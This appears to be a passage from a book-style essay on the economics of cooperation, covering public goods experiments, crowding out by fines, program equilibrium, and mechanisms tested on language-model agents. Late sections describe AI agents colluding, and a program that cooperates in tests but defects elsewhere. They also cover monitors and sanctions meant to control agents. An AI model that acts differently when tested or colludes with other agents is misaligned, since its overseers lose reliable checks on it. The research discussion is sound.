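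### Why conditional cooperators give less and less

The best evidence for unselfish motives comes from the public goods game, where people can contribute a little rather than all or nothing. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students in Zurich play the four-player version described earlier.

In a part of the experiment that took place only once, each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group the computer picked one member, whose table then determined a real contribution. A selfish person should therefore have written 0 in every row. Only 23 per cent did. Another 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, and 12 per cent raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then reduced them. The remaining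 10 per cent fitted none of these patterns.

No future round could reward these conditional cooperators, so their willingness to contribute is a virtue as defined at the start. But most of them gave less than the others did. The average table was close to

own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

Suppose everyone in a group starts by contributing 8 tokens, follows this rule, and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. Contributions then fall to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 tokens, and eventually settle at about 1.7. If people matched one another exactly, contributions would stay at 8.

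In the other part of the experiment, the same students played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, and stated before each round what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, more slowly than in the example. The students only partly adjusted their expectations to what others had just given, and in early rounds they gave more than their own tables implied. In simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter varied how people formed expectations and how closely they matched others. They concluded that imperfect matching caused the decline and that it would occur even without free riders.

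This is evidence for the discouragement that premise 3 of the argument for structure relies on. James Andreoni showed in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game. This counts against an older explanation of the decline, that people gradually learn that free riding earns them more, because contributions should not recover if people had simply learned to be selfish.

The tables may still overstate how many people have good motives. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reported in 2016 that many people who match the contributions of others also match those of computers, perhaps because they think matching earns the most money. Fischbacher and Gächter tried to prevent such misunderstandings with ten control questions that everybody had to answer correctly. Students who filled in the table after ten rounds of play also gave much the same answers as those who filled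 it in first.

The Zurich results seem to conflict with the Tilburg experiment, where few people returned cooperation in the last round. This may be partly because the Tilburg players could not return half a favour. Someone who would answer 10 tokens with 5 counts as a conditional cooperator in Zurich, but might defect if forced to choose between returning everything and nothing.

### Students and small stakes

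Most of these subjects were students playing anonymously for money. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, they earned $22 on average. Such experiments are better at showing what changes behaviour than at measuring how common virtue is. If cooperation rises when the same kind of student faces a higher δ, the students' unusual backgrounds cannot explain the rise, though other groups might respond more or less strongly. The share of students who cooperate in a single round may not carry over to other groups at all. Dreber and colleagues cite a study of a representative Dutch sample in which dislike of inequality seemed to matter more than it does among students.

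Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People who give up a dollar for a stranger might not give up a month's salary, but someone who cheats an anonymous partner out of 50 cents, which does little harm, may be scrupulous with a friend or a client. Experimenters also assign partners, whereas outside the laboratory people can look for honest ones. A reputation for good character may therefore be most valuable when people are choosing partners, before they begin to cooperate.

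## How incentives weaken or build good motives

The experiments described so far mostly changed people's incentives and took their motives as given. Hume's maxim that constitutions should be designed for knaves also depends on this assumption. If a rule that restrains knaves has no effect on honest people's motives, applying it to everyone does no harm. One can write the assumption as a formula:

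contribution = effect of motives + effect of the incentive + interaction.

The first term is what people would contribute without the incentive. The second is what the incentive would add if their motives didn't change, and the third, the interaction, is the remaining difference. Designing for knaves assumes that the interaction is zero. The incentive *crowds out* good motives when the interaction is negative and *crowds them in* when it is positive.

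Suppose 100 people play one round with Rose and Bill's payoffs, each against a partner who will cooperate, so cheating gains $2. Sixty of them have a scruple against cheating worth $3, and forty have none. Without a fine, the sixty cooperate. A $1 fine that every cheater must pay is too small to deter the other forty. If paying the fine also makes cheating feel like a purchase, so that the scruple shrinks to $0.50, the scruple and the fine together come to $1.50. That is less than the $2 gained by cheating, so nobody cooperates. The three terms are then 60, 0 and −60.

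| | Cooperators if scruples survive | Cooperators if a fine shrinks them for good |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 60 | 60 |
| Fine of $1 | 60 | 0 |
| Fine of $3 | 100 | 100 |
| After the fine ends | 60 | 0 |

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives can weaken good motives (crowding out) or strengthen them (crowding in), though crowding in was less common. A large fine works whether it weakens or strengthens those motives, at least while it lasts.

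### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known case, from ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at four o'clock. For four weeks, research assistants recorded how many parents came late. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and it went to the owner, not to the teacher who had to stay. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped it.

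| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation is that the fine replaced a duty with a price. Parents had seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her, but once lateness had a price, they bought as much of it as they wanted. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which every parent is selfish. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as having their child expelled. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. This easily explains why they kept coming late after the fine ended, since they had no reason to forget what they had learned. To explain it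 through social norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation, so the study is weaker evidence about conscience than its fame would lead readers to expect.

Another of their experiments fits the price explanation better. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. People promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than people promised nothing extra. The participants had no penalty to fear, so the small payment could not have lowered their scores by ruling one out.

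The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care data. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. For *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini got the managers to agree to calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again under the fine, and rose further after it ended. It increased most in families that had often been late from the start. But in a later online survey about a similar situation, respondents said a fine would make them late less often.

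A fine reduced late pick-ups at the 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that they fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town had worked out the scheme with parents and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved the parents' sense of duty. They may be right, but the town introduced all the features at once, and the threat of exclusion would also work on selfish parents.

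### A minimum that signals distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested for crowding out with no fine or price. In their 2006 experiment, one player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum gift, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the session, or leave the agent free to give any amount. Selfish agents give as little as they can, so a principal who expects selfishness should impose the minimum.

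When the minimum was 5 or 10, most agents gave less if the principal imposed it than if the principal let them choose freely, and the average gift fell. With a minimum of 20, the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. Most principals foresaw the problem and did not impose the two lower minimums.

Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, split the effect of a minimum into a direct gain and an interaction, which match the last two terms of the formula. Suppose the minimum is 10. An agent who would freely give nothing now gives 10, a direct gain of 10. An agent who would freely give 30 but reacts to the minimum by giving 20 produces an interaction of −10. If the population contains only these two types, the minimum lowers total giving when the second type is the majority.

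The agents seem to have resented the principal's decision to impose a minimum more than the minimum itself. When the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed a minimum of 10, the negative effect vanished, although the agents had the same options. In related experiments where the two sides had an informal agreement, the negative effect also disappeared if the minimum bound them both. This fits Hardin's preference for coercion that people have agreed to impose on one another.

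Ploner and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the two lower minimums and 364 students in Jena and Trento. Control again did some hidden harm, but the harm was small and rarely outweighed the benefit. The same students said in a questionnaire about imaginary jobs that control would reduce their motivation. In a further experiment, in which everyone received a flat fee whatever they chose, control did more harm than good. Hypothetical choices may therefore exaggerate the harm. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025) report four repetitions in *Hidden costs of control*. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, classifies their outcome as mixed.

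Control may do more damage in real jobs that are hard to supervise. Herz and Zihlmann introduced it into an existing working relationship with paid online workers. Performance fell on difficult tasks but not simple ones, mainly among workers who had previously shown a motive besides money. The finding supports the objection that rules are incomplete, since a night nurse's most valuable work is the hardest to specify.

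### Paying for blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many received money. He argued that payment discouraged people who wanted to give and attracted people with a reason to hide an illness. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of payment.

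In a 2008 study in Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested whether paying people discourages them from giving blood. They invited people to become blood donors, either without payment or for about $7. The payment reduced the number of women who agreed by almost half but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity, the drop among women disappeared. Perhaps the women did not want to look or feel as though they were giving blood for money.

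Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed more than 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts brought in more donors, and more valuable gifts had a larger effect. Some of these donors would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive, so total donations rose by less than the count at each drive suggests. In a later field trial by the same researchers, gift cards worth $5 to $15 also raised donations and had no long-term effect, unlike in Haifa, where the harm continued after the fine ended. The Swedish experiment measured willingness to become a donor, whereas the American studies counted donations, so the results can both be right. But together they don't support a general claim that payment reduces the supply of blood.

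### Why the interaction can be negative

Crowding out could happen in several ways. An incentive can change what people think a situation is about, as when parents treat a fine as a price. It can reveal what the person who set it thinks of them, as the imposed minimum did. Or it can make people feel they are no longer acting by their own choice. Psychologists began studying this loss of self-determination in the early 1970s, when Edward Deci found that students he had paid to solve puzzles spent less time on them once the payment stopped.

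Bowles and Polanía-Reyes add that incentives can affect how people learn new preferences. These effects may last after the incentive ends. If a fine for lateness merely offends people, their goodwill may return when the fine is removed, but it may not if they have learned to think of lateness as something they can buy.

Incentives can also reveal how willing other people are to cooperate. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, argue that a law should be softer when it signals how willing people are to contribute to the public good. A severe penalty for tax evasion might lead conditional cooperators to believe that most of their neighbours cheat. Deschamps and Pénin cite an experiment by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions significantly reduced cooperation where trust was initially high.

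However, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes show that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimise crowding out or even strengthen good motives. Bowles develops the case against governing by self-interest alone in his book *The Moral Economy*. A review of the book in *Boston Review* largely agrees but objects that a lawmaker who designs clever incentives without involving citizens in the deliberation resembles Plato's philosopher king more than Aristotle's legislator. The parents in Asnières did take part in the deliberation, but nobody has shown that this was why their fine worked.

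### Habits formed under good rules

Incentives may also create good motives where there were few before. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested this by having people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of two sets of conditions. Under the first, grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects, then always defecting) was clearly the better choice for someone unsure of their partner, while under the second it was not an equilibrium. Everyone then played one-shot games in which generosity could not earn them more. People who had played under the first set of conditions gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness.

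Peysakhovich and Rand's explanation is that people turn whatever usually benefits them into a rule of thumb and then follow it even when it doesn't. The effect was strongest among subjects who relied on such rules. The experimenters assigned subjects to the conditions, so the difference in conditions must have caused the difference in generosity. But the one-shot games came straight after the repeated ones, so it is unclear whether the effect would last a week. The study may have measured a temporary expectation about the other people in the room rather than a change of character.

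*Beyond institutional enforcement* (American Economic Association, 2021) describes an experiment by Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber in which groups played two identical public goods games, and an institution enforced cooperation in only one. Contributions generally rose in the other game too. This setup is closer to daily life, where the law covers some dealings and leaves others to conscience.

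Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2016), in *From Good Institutions to Good Norms*, found that among 707 people, those who lived with better institutions in daily life gave more in a dictator game but were hardly any more willing to punish a selfish stranger. This is a correlation, and people with good institutions may also be richer or have had more trusting parents, so in a second study the researchers varied the quality of a central punishment system in a public goods game. Better enforcement led to more generosity afterwards, but not to more punishment.

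That result conflicts with Peysakhovich and Rand's finding on punishment, perhaps because their players had to deter cheats themselves, while Stagnaro and colleagues' players could leave that to the central system. If so, a good court may make people kinder but no more willing to punish cheats themselves, and the second-order free-rider problem would return if the court closed.

*Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) makes the broadest comparison, covering 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice in private and was asked to report the first roll. A report of one to five paid that many units of money, and a six paid nothing. No one could catch an individual liar, but a group's average could be compared with the 2.5 units expected if everyone was honest and the 5 units if everyone claimed a five. A student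 who wanted to feel honest could report the better of the two rolls, and if everyone did that, the average would be about 3.5.

Students were less honest in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Gächter and Schulz used figures for these violations from 2003, when the students were too young to have contributed to them, so the students' own dishonesty cannot have caused the violations. However, older habits passed down in families could have caused both the corruption and the lying. The researchers describe the result as consistent with institutions and values that evolve together.

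### What the court leaves behind

If good rules can form good motives, some of what looks like virtue is the result of past rules. In the first comparison of the two explanations, Rose's scruples kept her cooperating after the court closed. She may have acquired those scruples by dealing for years with people whom the court kept honest. Her behaviour shows that cooperation can continue for a while without the court, but not that her children, who will grow up without one, will have the same scruples.

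The gap between Boston and Athens in the punishment experiments may likewise be partly due to the institutions the players grew up with. If so, spending on institutions also helps build good character.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how the group behaved before it was introduced. A $1 fine would achieve nothing among a hundred people with no scruples, but there would be no goodwill for it to destroy. If the same fine were imposed on the hundred people in the table, sixty of them could stop cooperating. Rules designed for knaves are therefore safest among people who already behave like knaves, and riskiest in groups that were cooperating well without them.

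## Commitment devices open to artificial agents

Software already trades shares and bids for advertising space on its owners' behalf, and it differs from people in several ways that affect cooperation. For example, a fine, which can change how parents feel about coming late, cannot change what a finished program does unless somebody rewrites the program.

Two copies of a program are exactly alike, while people can only guess how alike they are. Copies make the same move in the same situation unless they use random numbers. This makes cooperation easier for players who treat their own move as evidence about the other's. The chance that copies match is close to 1, well above the 5/7 that such players need in order to cooperate with Rose and Bill's payoffs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) discusses the idea that agents should sometimes cooperate with opponents that are merely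 similar. But copying also helps cheats, as the Southampton team showed when it filled a tournament with programs that recognised one another.

Resetting a program mostly makes cooperation harder. A program that has lost its memory of a betrayal can't retaliate, and a rival who gets hold of a copy can rehearse a deal against it thousands of times, restoring it after each attempt, until some way of cheating works. Renaming also makes cooperation harder, because a program can change its name even more easily than an online trader can.

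Inspection usually helps cooperation. Rose can't read Bill's mind, but she can read his program, or run it and see what it does. Owners don't always want their programs inspected, though. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist points out that trading firms hide their code because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

Code can also bind its owner. People who mean to cooperate can change their minds at the last moment, which was a problem for Gauthier's account of visibly trustworthy people. A program follows its code unless someone changes it. That makes promises easier to believe, but also threats, including those meant to extort.

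### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which Rose and Bill don't choose moves themselves. Each submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and each then makes a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. According to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, others had studied this kind of game since 1984 and had found the same cooperative program as Tennenholtz:

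*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If Rose and Bill both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets $3. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects, and the most he can get is $1. Neither can gain by switching, so submitting the two copies is an equilibrium, even though the game lasts one round and neither player has to worry about reputation or legal penalties. Binmore objected to the question "What if everyone did that?" on the grounds that Rose's choice doesn't change Bill's, but here her choice of program determines what his program does.

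The equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the programs' exact text. If one player types an extra space, or writes the same rule the other way round ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"), both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

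### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues instead propose a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Differences in spacing or programming language no longer matter, because the proof is about what the other program does. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

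The outcome is less obvious when two such programs meet, because each has to prove that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen. Around 95 per cent expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

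In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, the programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, "both programs cooperate" therefore has a proof, so the programs find it and cooperate.

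No real program can search forever, but Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if each program checks proofs only up to some sufficiently large length. A blind search would still be extremely slow, but programs that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

The same logic can produce defection. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect seems more trusting, and it never exploits anyone. But two copies that search long enough for a proof will defect against each other, because the prediction that both will defect is now self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from this rule to the more suspicious one, which is to cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate.

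Earlier work left open what happens when the trusting program meets the suspicious one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for their own proof system, with a computer-checked proof. The two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, so they must make opposite moves against each other. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the trusting program cooperates. The suspicious program's owner gets $5 and the other owner gets nothing.

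Barasz and colleagues' original program cooperates even with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which they saw as a flaw. They designed a more prudent version that cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This could matter in a population where unconditional cooperators would otherwise spread and let defectors in. Critch and colleagues think that prudent programs could drive out the unconditional cooperators, leaving defectors with fewer victims. Critch and colleagues did not know whether a prudent program could work with a limited search.

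### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating

Rose's program could also run Bill's and copy its move. But if Bill's program does the same, each runs the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having Rose's program cooperate with a small probability ε without running Bill's. Otherwise, it runs Bill's program and copies its move.

If both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, Rose's program cooperates immediately one time in ten. Otherwise it runs Bill's program, which either cooperates immediately or runs Rose's, and so on. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates immediately, and every program before it copies that move. Both players therefore get $3 every time, after an average of nine simulations.

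If Bill submits a constant defector instead, Rose's program still cooperates one time in ten, so he averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = $1.40. He might do better by defecting only occasionally. If his program defects with probability *d*, hers cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*d*, and his average works out at

3 − (1 − 3ε)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*².

When ε is at most 1/3, any defection lowers his payoff. When ε is 0.4, defecting one time in six raises it to about $3.02, so the pair of programs is no longer an equilibrium. The limit of 1/3 corresponds to tit-for-tat's requirement of a continuation probability of at least 2/3. Oesterheld notes the similarity, though here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

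Rose and Bill don't have to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that a program using proofs and one using simulation cooperate with each other. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against both.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program must run two others, so at ε = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average and their number grows exponentially. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which makes the simulations stop together. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome possible in Tennenholtz's game.

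### Mediators and contracts

Rose and Bill could hand their decisions to a third party instead of reading each other's programs. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed such *mediators* in 2009. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a mediator as a third party that sees who has delegated and then moves for those players, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. It has no control over players who don't delegate.

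Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| Rose's payoff | Bill delegates | Bill cooperates himself | Bill defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Rose cooperates herself** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Rose defects herself** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If Bill delegates, Rose does best to delegate too, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium worth $3 to each of them. Delegating never earns her less than defecting, whatever Bill does. She therefore needs less confidence in Bill than she would in a repeated game, because any chance that he will delegate is reason enough for her to delegate.

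Tewolde and colleagues use *contract* to mean an agreement that moves money between the players according to what they do, without adding any from outside. For example, Rose and Bill might agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator $2.50.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | Rose 3, Bill 3 | Rose 2.50, Bill 2.50 |
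| **Rose defects** | Rose 2.50, Bill 2.50 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A payment of exactly $2 would also make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but a player facing a cooperator would earn $3 from either move. The court's fine for defecting against a cooperator left a stag hunt, but here the money goes to the victim, so one payment removes both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated.

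Both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that promises the players make separately do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bill has promised to pay $2.50 if he cheats. Instead of making the same promise, Rose offers him $1.10 if he cooperates while she defects. Bill then does best to cooperate whatever she does, so Rose defects and keeps $3.90. If the contract binds nobody until both have signed the same terms, she can't change her half while his stays in force.

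Software could make such contracts easy to enforce, since both players can deposit money with a program that pays it out automatically. But these contracts would be as incomplete as other rules, since a program can't measure the night nurse's attention to a frightened patient any better than an inspector can.

### What can still go wrong

These devices make cooperation possible without ruling out worse outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. They add that universal defection remains an equilibrium, in which everyone rejects any contract on offer. It is also an equilibrium for two players to submit programs that always defect.

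Lopsided deals can be stable too. In an example that Oesterheld gives Filan, one program always cooperates with a second, which cooperates 60 per cent of the time, and each defects against any other program. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, the first player averages $1.80 and the second $3.80. The first player has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn at most $1.

Reading another player's program is also useless if that player runs a different one. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always switch to a program that makes whatever move they want but looks the same to the other side. They prove that, unless players randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which for Rose and Bill means mutual defection.

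But imperfect checks may be enough. Suppose Rose's program detects a switch with probability *q* and defects when it does. The calculation is then the same as for reputation, so Bill has no reason to switch to a defector if *q* is at least 1/2.

Large neural networks raise a different problem because their behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers set in training. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what such a network will do. Simulation requires only running the network, not understanding it, but Bill may not want to give Rose a working copy that she could search for weaknesses. If he lets her test it only on examples he chooses, it might cooperate in the tests and defect elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction.

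### Is a readable disposition structure or virtue?

Under the contract, Rose cooperates because defecting would cost her money, so her cooperation clearly comes from the incentive structure. A program that cooperates once it has proved that the other player will cooperate is harder to classify, because defecting at that point would earn its owner $2 more.

Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, and then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Because the statement isn't a contract and adds no enforcement, it works only if each institution already has a policy and culture of cooperating with anyone it knows will cooperate. This disposition seems like a form of character.

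But virtue, as defined at the start, means being willing to cooperate at a net loss, and a selfish Rose loses nothing by submitting the program. Against a copy of itself, it earns her $3, while a program that always defects would earn her $1. It earns more because Bill's program can read hers, which is a feature of the situation, not of her motives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people sometimes use the word "institution" for arrangements that make conditional commitments binding. The program is such an arrangement for Rose, so its readable disposition counts as structure.

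This would change if Rose could alter the program without Bill noticing. If she were selfish, she would make it defect and collect $5. If she left it alone, she would be giving up $2 that nobody could have stopped her from taking, and the cooperation would be due to her virtue rather than to the program.

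## Mechanisms tested on language-model agents

Rose can inspect Bill's program, but nobody can yet read a large language model well enough to prove what it will do. Mediators, contracts and penalties don't require such a proof, because they change the consequences of an act. Some researchers therefore want to rely on them for *language-model agents*, models that act over many steps toward a goal someone has given them.

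### The structural argument for AI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single system. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the report. Testing each agent on its own would not reveal what the network can do or whether its members will collude. The paper proposes four layers of defence. The primary one is the design of the market in which agents deal with one another, and the others are the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation.

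Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, build on that proposal and come closer to Hobbes. They doubt that training can guarantee an agent's goals. In one experiment they describe, agents trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end still ran to the right and ignored the coin after researchers moved it. Pierucci and colleagues propose governing agents with published rules, a monitor that detects violations and a controller that fines or suspends offenders. As Hobbes required, the sanction must exceed the most any agent could gain by breaking a rule. Compliance is then "incentive-compatible rather than disposition-dependent". Like Tomašev and colleagues, they present this system as a complement to training.

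People also obey rules out of conscience, shame or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that AI agents lack reliable equivalents, and conclude that formal penalties matter even more for them. But they subtract the sanction from the agent's utility, which assumes that the agent cares about what the penalty takes away. A fine of any size would not deter an agent whose goal is unaffected by fines.

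### Four mechanisms and six selfish models

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to compare several mechanisms on the same language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and had the models play in every possible combination.

Two of the four games were a three-player public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each receives it. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price receives that price plus $2 and the other receives the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut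 the other until both reach $2.

Under repetition, the same players played another round together with probability 0.8. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw how each new partner had acted in the last few rounds. A fuller version of this record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the group voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning design.

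The table gives average payoffs, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
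| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Contracts owe their overall lead mostly to the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition did better than either contracts or mediators.

The theory does not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem about what mediators and contracts can sustain also covers repetition and reputation, and all the proofs rely on threats like those in grim trigger. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect for mediators and contracts, and also for repetition and the fuller record if another round is likely enough. With the basic record, players cannot tell whether a partner defected to cheat or to punish a cheat, so the proof yields only an ordinary equilibrium, whose threats need not be credible. The same is true of the experiments,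 which showed players only the last three rounds.

A continuation probability of 0.8 should have been enough to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation becomes an equilibrium at 1/2 and grim trigger becomes risk-dominant at 2/3. But universal defection is always an equilibrium too, and the mechanisms differ in how much players must trust one another to reach the cooperative one. Under a well-designed contract they need no trust, because cooperating is best whatever the others do. A group needs only one good proposal, and in the public goods game 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case.

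Under reputation, by contrast, a model had to guess how a series of strangers would react to its record. The models expressed doubts about the other players in 58 per cent of their written reasoning. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. More information did not help, although in theory players need it to make punishment credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation rose when the chance of another round fell, which is the opposite of what the incentives imply.

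### Selection among the models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and adjusted the shares over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others drove it out. Premise 3 of the argument for structure predicts this outcome for unprotected cooperators.

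With mechanisms, selection instead raised the average payoff, to 0.99 under repetition and almost exactly 1 under mediators and contracts. Models that missed chances to cooperate now earned less, so their share shrank and the other models met one another more often. Early success did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, the small Qwen model earned the second-highest payoff against the original mix of models but finished second from last.

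However, the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models, so no new strategies could appear. García and van Veelen showed that a sequence of mutants can undo any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their result depends on new strategies appearing. The figures near 1 show that cooperative models win among these six, but they don't show that cooperation would last once developers began to train new models to exploit it.

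### Cooperating on selfish instructions

These models were told to maximise their own points, which made them close to Kant's race of intelligent devils, and under the right rules they mostly cooperated. According to another model's classification, their written reasons usually concerned their own payoff or the game's equilibrium. This is good evidence that rules can produce cooperation without good motives, at least where enforcement is already guaranteed. In these experiments, the researchers' software carried out every contract, and no mediator could take a bribe.

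The experiment varied the structure but gave every model the same selfish goal, so it cannot show that structure matters more than character. The score of 0.07 also isn't evidence that the models have bad characters, because a model that defects when told to maximise its points is following instructions and might behave differently without them.

Tewolde and colleagues test selfish agents because companies and users may choose not to train or prompt their models to be kind, and a mechanism can still protect other people from those models. They also warn that mechanisms that help agents cooperate can help them collude.

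### A market with a mediator

Contracts did much worse when agents had to sign one for every deal. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 in a market for 200 rounds and told them to pursue only their own utility. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing. Starting in round 51, the researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated.

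| Mechanism | How it worked | Utility per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | carried out a trade for free if both sides asked | 1,556 |
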